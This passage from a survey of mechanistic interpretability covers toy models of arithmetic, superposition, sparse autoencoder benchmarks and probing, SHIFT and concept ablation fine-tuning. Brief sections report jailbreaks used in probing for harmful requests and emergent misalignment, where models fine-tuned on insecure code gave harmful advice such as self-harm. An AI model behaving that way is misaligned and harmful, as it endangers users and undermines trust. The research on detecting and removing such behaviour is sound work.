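A question such as "what month is six months after August?" matches the toy task much more closely than ordinary addition does, because months wrap around. Researchers had also already found that language models represent months and weekdays in circles, so it was natural to expect a model to answer by moving around a circle of 12 months.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. When the researchers transferred the relevant activations from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. In the other direction, activations from 6 + 8 made it answer "February" to a question about months. When the model got a month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the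 transfer showed that in 63% of cases it had computed the correct sum but failed to convert it into a month.

The addition itself does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do much of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form one group per period, and the neurons in each group jointly indicate the answer's position on that period's circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites this result to warn against talking about "the" addition circuit, because several parallel computations determine the answer only in combination.

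Two features of the small network therefore carried over, the representation of numbers on several circles and the use of those circles together to single out one answer. The particular frequencies did not, and neither did the modular algorithm on the questions about months. Nobody has shown that large models multiply sines and cosines as the Clock does. The explanations of large models are also less complete. Nanda and colleagues could account for their network from input to output, but Feucht and colleagues did not study how 14 becomes February and cannot assume that other models use the same mechanism.

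Someone who had studied only the small network would have known to look for waves in a language model, but would probably have guessed wrong about how it handles months. They would have needed experiments on the model itself to find out.

### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, who was first author on the trojan tests, criticised this line of research in 2023. Casper accepts that Nanda and colleagues left little room for doubt about how their network works, but objects to the choice of task. A program for modular addition is easy to write, so researchers have a good idea of what they might find in the network. People use neural networks for problems that they can't write a program for. Casper thinks the hard part of explaining a network trained on such a problem will be coming up with the right hypothesis, a problem comparable to writing programs automatically. Researchers who study tasks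 with simple solutions and rely on human experts for hypotheses avoid that problem without making it easier to solve.

Casper also points out that a simple explanation may fit only because researchers chose simple examples. One study of GPT-2 Small used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to a person whose name the model must supply. The researchers concluded that the model finds all the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives a pair to someone. The rule gives Alice, because Bob and Charlie each appear twice, but GPT-2 Small correctly answered Charlie.

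One reply is that the solution to modular addition was not easy to guess. Nanda did not expect a network to use Fourier transforms, and the team found the method only after noticing that the activations were periodic. Modular multiplication was even harder to work out, although it is just as simple to program. Earlier work had suggested that networks solve it with a less interpretable algorithm than the one they use for addition, because their activations looked like a mix of all frequencies.

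*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from using a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. The form suited to multiplication reveals a simple structure in the same networks, which multiply numbers by adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2². Adding the exponents gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as does 3 × 4 = 12. This supports Casper's view that finding the hypothesis is the hard part, but it also suggests that small tasks can give researchers some practice at it.

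Nanda defends toy problems as a way to explain confusing phenomena. The researcher finds the simplest network that shows the phenomenon, works out how it functions, and checks whether the lessons hold in other networks. Besides grokking, Nanda cites induction heads, attention components that recognise a repeated sequence and continue it. Researchers discovered them in two-layer models and later found them in every model they examined, and knowing about them helped in analysing GPT-2 Small. Toy models also contributed to the theory of superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons. Even so, Nanda was less enthusiastic about algorithmic tasks in general than about several other kinds of interpretability research.

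Casper agrees that exploratory work on toy problems is worthwhile but thinks it should not take up most of the field's effort. Casper also thinks mechanistic interpretability can scale up only if machines learn to produce the hypotheses. One commenter thought this went too far and suggested that people could keep contributing, as long as the human labour needed grows much more slowly than the size of the network.

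### Networks without a ready explanation

Casper followed the criticism with a challenge whose answers were harder to guess. Casper trained two small networks, an image classifier for handwritten digits and a transformer that took pairs of numbers, each on labels generated by a secret rule. Contestants had to find each rule by studying the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published solutions to both later in 2023. Researchers can therefore sometimes find the right hypothesis without knowing the task, although these contestants knew that a person had written a rule for them to find.

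In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. The tasks are public, so the difficulty is working out how the networks solve them. In one task, a network reads a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second largest. The largest network that the Center believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It had put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters without fully understanding it.

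Casper worried that researchers can guess a network's mechanism when they know a simple solution to its task. A short program can find the second-largest number in a list, but knowing this has not been enough for researchers to explain the network trained to do it. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues explained had more than 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as this network, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain.

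### Building a network around a known circuit

Another way to get a ground truth is to choose the circuit first and then train a network to have it. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) does this for 86 small transformers. An existing tool, Tracr, converts a program directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the result is very unlike a normally trained network. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks to get more realistic weights.

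Suppose a program counts the letter *a* in a string and then checks whether the count exceeds three. The researchers assign each step to particular components of a new transformer. During training, they run the transformer on one string but replace the counting component's activations with those from a second string. They train it to give the answer the program would give for the first string if it used the second string's count. They also swap the activations of components that have no assigned step, and penalise the transformer if its answer changes. Without this penalty, the unassigned components did part of the computation, so the transformer's actual circuit differed from the intended one.

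The circuit comes from a program in 85 cases, and in the remaining one it is a simplified version of the GPT-2 Small circuit for Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits, scoring each on how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison found the two about equally good, but it relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may have been wrong. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but an improved version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

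These scores measure whether a method finds the right components and connections. Someone still has to work out what the components compute, which Casper considers the hardest step. The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such easy cases won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. However, they found that their training procedure had left the models with unusually small gradients, which may explain why some of the gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might still work on a network trained in the ordinary way.

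## From toy models of superposition to sparse autoencoders

Large networks would be much easier to explain if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout. Some neurons in image classifiers do, but most neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a possible reason, called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them partly overlapping directions.

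This idea led researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they hoped would separate the overlapping features. The case for SAEs combines three claims: that large networks use superposition, that SAEs recover the features a network actually uses, and that this makes SAEs more useful than simpler tools. None of these claims implies the next. The toy model gave good evidence that superposition can happen and some reason to hope that SAEs would recover features, but no evidence that they would be more useful than simpler tools.

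### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues generated lists of *n* made-up features. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability *S* and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network has to squeeze the list *x* into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W* is a vector in *m*-dimensional space that represents one feature. Training reduces the error Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)², where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*.

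Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the *m* most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are usually present, but stores extra ones when they are rare. Given two dimensions and five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the network arranged its five arrows as a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

To see how this works, give each arrow a length of 1.203 and set every entry of *b* to −0.447. (A trained network also uses a negative *b*, though not exactly this one.) The network's output then depends on which features are present:

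| Features present at full strength | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, its arrow overlaps a little with those of its neighbours, but the negative *b* cancels the overlap. The two arrows on the far side give negative numbers, which the ReLU sets to zero. When features 1 and 3 occur together, their arrows add up to a short arrow pointing exactly along feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2 and misses the two that are present.

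Storing five features in two dimensions works well when the features are sparse, because they rarely occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, exactly one of the five is present in about 20% of inputs, and two or more in only about 2%. If each were present half the time, two or more would occur together in 81% of inputs, and the network would do better to store only two features, without overlap. Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets, by dividing the squared length of its arrow by the total squared overlap of all arrows with its direction. In the pentagon, each feature gets 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²), or two-fifths of a dimension.

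"Toy Models of Superposition" showed clearly that a trained network can use superposition, because the researchers had made the features and knew what they were. It also showed that a network can compute with features stored this way, in an experiment where networks with 40 neurons took the absolute values of more than 40 features. The evidence about real networks was indirect. Some neurons in the toy networks responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, much like neurons that researchers had seen in language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise, but thought the neat geometry might be "too elegant to be true" outside the toy model.

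### Separating the features again

Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers could one day list every feature in a model. Such a list would be a step towards showing, for example, that no feature connected with deception is involved in a certain kind of decision. One way to make it possible is to train models without superposition, but this would probably make them much less capable. Another is to train the model normally and find the feature directions afterwards, which is what an SAE is designed to do.

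An SAE takes a list of activations *a* and computes a much longer list *z*, which has one entry for each feature in its dictionary. It then tries to rebuild *a* from *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀*a* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*â* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

In the standard version, training reduces the loss

‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*zⱼ*|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of *z* to zero, and *λ* sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. L0 is the number of features active at once. Some newer designs fix L0 directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

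In the pentagon example, the penalty is needed because any two arrows along different lines are enough to rebuild every point in the plane, so an SAE trained only for accuracy need not find all five. If the activations lie at the tip of arrow 1, an SAE could rebuild them using 1.618 each of arrows 2 and 5, with a penalty of 3.24*λ*. Using arrow 1 instead gives a penalty of only *λ*. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the correct answer uses arrows 1 and 3 and has a penalty of 2*λ*, while the wrong answer uses 0.618 of arrow 2 and has a penalty of 0.618*λ*. The penalty therefore favors the right features only if such pairs rarely occur together.

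### Tests with known features

Researchers can check whether SAEs recover features by making activations from directions they have chosen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests of this kind typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct size and L0.

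When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other leading designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of 3,200), although their reconstructions captured about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as in language. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Every design captured about 71% of the variation, so this score did not show which SAE had found more of the true features.

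In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They scored each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best, using F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with the right labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

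The SAEs had a quarter as many features as the data, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models are also too small to represent every feature. This made perfect recovery impossible. The test was easier in another way, because every feature in the data was a direction. Poor results here therefore can't be explained by the possibility that concepts aren't stored as directions, which is a common excuse for SAEs on language models.

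### From one layer to the largest models

Researchers had moved to real language models well before these tests. In 2023, Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported results for SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Features in these small models responded to things like DNA sequences and legal terms. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Much of the later research uses Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models.

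Nobody knows the true features of these models, so researchers relied on substitute measures such as reconstruction error and automated interpretability scores. To compute an interpretability score, they have a language model describe a feature based on some texts that activate it. They then test how well a language model can use the description to predict which other texts, or which words in them, activate the feature.

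In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network test that some saliency maps had failed. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions got similar interpretability scores. As a control, they gave the trained model noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

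The Anthropic team had made the same comparison in 2023 with its one-layer model, and the scores did separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between the two in their smaller models. The scores were therefore a better check on small models than on the large ones people wanted to check.

A likely explanation is that language is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find features that are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that didn't show up in the scores. Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. SAEs do seem to pick up something learned in training,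 but a high interpretability score doesn't show that they have.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a milder version, each direction could move up to about 37° from its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, the milder version nearly matched normal SAEs on three standard tests:

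| Test | Normal SAE | Directions kept near random values |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test might change the country in which the model places Paris while leaving the language spoken there alone.

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they look, because the 37° limit leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction within it can be 0.8 parts random and 0.6 parts learned. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variation captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one SAE design, and the editing score in another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Concept detection barely declined, but the SAEs had 73,728 features, and some of that many will match a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism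 of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

### Probing

If the standard scores can't show whether SAEs have found the right features, a downstream task of the kind Marks recommends may be more informative. Probing looked like a good candidate. An ordinary probe uses every number in the activations and can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less likely to do so, provided the features match real concepts.

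Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE probes improve results on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then compared results on separate test data with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of clean training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

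The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. They tried as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half the examples. They also tested probes on prompts that differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When the prompts differed, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard way to train an ordinary probe.

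Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been running a similar test. In results published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They kept some jailbreaks and datasets for testing only. They also included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful passage.

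An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.999 even on the new prompts. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the researchers trained ordinary probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUROC on new prompts fell by about 0.04 to 0.05, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

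Smith and colleagues were unsure what had gone wrong. The SAEs may have missed or distorted the right features, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of features. Even in the second case, people still want to detect harmful intent, and an ordinary probe can do it.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models towards them. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, taken from automatically generated labels for SAE features. To score steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating made it zero.

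| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference between average activations is the simple kind of steering vector, and it beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering. Even a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 for detection. But much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from their labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to find the best feature for each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. The ordinary probe was also excellent at detecting concepts and almost useless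 for steering, so a direction that works for detection doesn't necessarily work for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They labelled SAE features by matching them to the tags users had given Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting.

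This is good evidence that some SAE features control what their labels describe. It's weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept somebody needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on the SAEs. They also took the LoRA score from the original concepts, and LoRA might have done better with the new, simpler labels, as prompting did. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to a model, which makes it less suitable for products than for research.

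### What DeepMind changed

After its probing results, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues say that their own experiment would not have been enough to change course. They were also influenced by the results on probing and steering and by a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat simpler methods should not be so hard to find. Most of the successes involved rather contrived problems, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. The team thought the field had probably put too much effort into SAEs, though they expected some uses to remain.

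Much of that effort had gone into improving reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. Smith and colleagues advised researchers to do much less of this and study why SAEs fail on downstream tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-task study, likewise suggests reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, the Matching Pursuit design had the best reconstruction but poor features, while the Matryoshka design had the best features despite poor reconstruction. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models. The synthetic data helps to explain it because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could control how much the features overlapped. As they increased the overlap, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction got better and its features got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps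 between directions.

### A toy result that carried over

Synthetic data can also reveal a problem that researchers then find in language models. Researchers had usually treated the choice of L0 as a matter of taste, with a lower L0 giving simpler explanations and a higher one better reconstruction. In an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a right value and that an SAE with the wrong one learns the wrong features.

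Suppose half of a set of texts are about France and the other half are about both France and wine. The true features are "France" and "wine", and a text has 1.5 of them on average. If an SAE can use only one feature per text and learns the true features, it leaves wine unexplained in half the texts. It can reconstruct everything perfectly by learning "France" and "France with wine" instead, but then it has no separate feature for wine.

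Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this kind of mixing in toy data when L0 was too low, and a different kind when it was too high. Their method for estimating the right L0 gave the correct answer in the toy data, and in language models its estimate agreed with the L0 at which probes built from SAE features worked best. They concluded that most SAEs in common use had an L0 that was too low. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, but even with the highest L0 available for each size of SAE they tested, they could not beat ordinary probes. Setting L0 correctly may therefore improve SAEs without making them the best tool for probing.

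This prediction probably carried over because it requires few assumptions. When any SAE has too few active features, mixing concepts that tend to occur together lowers its training loss, as it does in the toy model. The pentagon, however, depends on features being equally common and equally important, which is unlikely in a language model.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

Probes and steering vectors require someone to choose a concept and collect examples of it. SAEs learn features without either step, so they may be more useful for discovering new concepts than for detecting known ones.

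Smith and colleagues had one success of this sort. Among the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, they found one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using only ordinary probes. They fixed the data before the final comparison, and the fix also helped the ordinary probes, which went on to beat the SAEs. In the 113-task study, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text similarly drew attention to wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset.

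Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could also discover similar faults with a simpler method, by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts that activated it most strongly. An SAE may still save time, since researchers can look through its labelled features at once, and they can use an SAE for one model to check data intended for another. Smith and colleagues also saw promise in using SAEs to suggest hypotheses about text datasets, investigate mysterious failures and audit models for hidden behaviours.

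## Removing gender cues from a classifier of biographies

Ordinary probes outperformed SAEs on tasks where researchers had labelled examples of the concept they wanted to detect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set a task without such examples. Marks later used their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), as an example of a fair comparison.

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues kept only professors and nurses, and built a training set in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They wanted a classifier that recognises profession regardless of gender, so they tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that had only learned to tell men from women would get every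 training example right but only half of the test examples.

### How SHIFT works

The researchers ran each biography through Pythia-70M, averaged the activations of its tokens in the second-to-last layer, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They then looked for the SAE features that the classifier relied on. They had SAEs for every layer of the model, so switching off each feature in turn would have been slow. Instead they estimated the effect on the classifier's error *m* of setting a feature with activation *a* to zero:

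change in *m* ≈ −*a* · ∂*m*/∂*a*

If a feature has activation 2 and the error falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation, removing the feature should raise the error by about 0.6. Because the derivative can change as the activation falls, it was averaged over ten points between the original activation and zero, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. On a separate grammar task, these estimates were close to the measured effect of switching features off.

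This produced a list of 67 features, some related to gender and others to profession. Nothing in the training data could separate the two, so the researchers had to sort the features by hand. For each feature, they read the passages of general text that activated it most and looked at which words it made more likely. One feature responded to female words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

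As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still switched off. Most of the gender information was gone, so the classifier had to rely on the other information that remained.

### The results

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with one competing method under the same restrictions, and with three reference points that used the balanced data withheld from SHIFT. The competing method, concept bottleneck probing, classifies each biography using only how similar its activations are to those of 20 chosen keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

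| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| *With balanced data:* removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| *With balanced data:* removing 55 features | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| *With balanced data:* ordinary training | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

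The gender column gives the accuracy when "professor" is read as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the accuracy on the group, out of four, that the classifier handled worst. Since the groups are equal in size, we can also calculate from the first two columns how the errors were distributed. The unrepaired classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% on the other two groups. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were about 95% and 91%.

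The researchers' judgement of the features was as good as a selection based on labels. Removing the 55 features that balanced data identified as most responsible for gender gave the same accuracy on profession and lower accuracy on the worst group. Using an SAE also mattered, because Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT with neurons but gave up when they could interpret hardly any of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the most important features for this task an average interpretability score of 81.5, compared with 36 for the most important neurons.

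### What makes the fight fair

Most methods for removing an unwanted cue need some labelled data in which the cue points to the wrong answer, such as a few biographies of male nurses. This test did not allow such data, but SHIFT could use the biased biographies, the model, and unlabelled text from elsewhere.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to care about this restriction. The first is the hospital problem, where each class of X-ray comes from a different source. The second concerns advanced language models trained on human approval. If people can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, approval and good behaviour will predict the training signal equally well, and no labels will distinguish them.

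With professors and nurses, however, separate labels are easy to get. Anyone could find some male nurses or have a language model write biographies of them, and ordinary training on the balanced data would then beat SHIFT, as Marks concedes. The last row of the table suggests by how much, since such training reached 91.9% on the worst group, against 89% for SHIFT. The gap is small, but SHIFT also takes much more work, because someone has to read 67 features.

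### Deleting the words

Marks overlooked a crude alternative, which is to delete the gendered words before training an ordinary classifier. This method is within the rules and uses no extra labels or SAE.

Marks worries that SHIFT may be "fancy token deletion", just as some saliency maps turned out to be fancy edge detection. The paper's appendix gives some reason to think so, since many of the features in the classifier's circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. Switching off a feature that responds to "she" has much the same effect as deleting "she", so we can't tell from SHIFT's success here whether it could remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

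To find out, researchers would need a task where deleting words fails. Suppose all the professors had written their own biographies and an agency had written all the nurses'. The biographies would differ in tone and phrasing, which researchers couldn't remove by deleting a list of words. Deletion could also fail if one word signaled both gender and profession. A "sister" in a British hospital is a senior nurse, so deleting the word because it is female would also remove evidence of her profession. SHIFT might do better if the SAE had separate features for hospital sisters and family ones. Marks acknowledges that SHIFT might fail on such tasks too.

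Several of the findings hold even with such a simple alternative available. People could tell from a feature's description how it would affect a classifier it had not been built for, and removing the features they chose ended the classifier's dependence on gender and raised its accuracy on profession. These results would be very unlikely if the descriptions were illusions. They are weaker evidence that the SAE had found anything as abstract as gender, since features for individual words would have been enough to produce them.

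SHIFT may also have an advantage that the experiment did not test. People have to suspect that gender is the problem before they think to delete gendered words. Someone who didn't suspect it could have read the 67 features, noticed how many concerned women and men, and then deleted the words. But Marks and colleagues had created the correlation and knew what to look for, so the experiment can't show how well SHIFT works for someone who doesn't.

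### From a demonstration to a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a way to score SAEs. They reasoned that a better SAE should allow a cleaner repair. If *A* is accuracy on profession, the score is

(*A*_after − *A*_before) / (*A*_balanced − *A*_before),

where *A*_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained with the right labels. SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

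A language model judged the features instead of people. Its agreement with human labels was moderate (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A faster version used no judge and removed the features that most affected a probe trained to detect gender. The two versions gave similar rankings, but the faster one needs gender labels, which the original task ruled out. It measures whether an SAE concentrates information about gender in a few features, but no longer tests whether a person could recognise those features.

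Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the score in a larger suite, *SAEBench*, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal, and used the suite to compare more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on this measure in Gemma 2 2B despite their worse reconstruction, but the advantage disappeared in the much smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the suite's tasks, which they kept so that the suite would cover a wide range of criteria.

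The score now looks unreliable even for comparing SAEs with one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied it to synthetic data with known features. Of the 35 trained SAEs, 11 scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score higher when the test removed ten features (a correlation of 0.65) but lower when it removed 500 (−0.64).

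Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that scores rose, on average, as an SAE was trained. Chanin found that scores fell for two of four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, even with only ten features removed. Chanin's training runs were much longer, at 1.5 billion tokens instead of about 200 million, so the earlier check may have stopped too soon. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, recommends that researchers stop using the measure.

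If an SAE with worse features can produce a better repair, then a good repair is not much evidence that the model really uses those features. The original demonstration's accuracy figures alone therefore support SHIFT less than they seemed to, but the human ratings and the successful choice of features still count in its favour.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier after training. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues, including Marks, introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which intervenes while a language model is learning. Researchers first identify directions in its activations that stand for an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, they remove the part of the activations that lies along those directions. For a direction *v* of length 1, the activations *a* become

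*a* − (*a·v*)*v*.

The model then can't reduce its training error by using that direction and has to learn the task in some other way.

One test of CAFT used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task leads to broad misbehaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security holes. The models also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question about lifestyle.

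Deleting words would not help much when a model is fine-tuned on insecure code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that the model learns both how to write insecure code and the malicious character of someone who would hide it. When Betley and colleagues presented the insecure code as teaching material, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The unwanted cue therefore seems to lie in what the code implies about its author rather than in particular words.

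Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compare CAFT's results on a model with 32 billion parameters with those of their own method, GRASP:

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Insecure code when given the trained task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, directions from PCA | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, directions from an SAE | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| GRASP | 0.0 | 92.3 |

A high score in the last column means that the model learned the narrow task (before fine-tuning, it wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time). The figures for misaligned answers exclude incoherent ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older and simpler technique than an SAE, finds the directions along which data vary most. CAFT removed most of the misalignment with PCA but less than half with the SAE, which interfered slightly less with learning the task. This supports the idea of removing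 a concept during training, but gives no reason to prefer SAEs for finding it.

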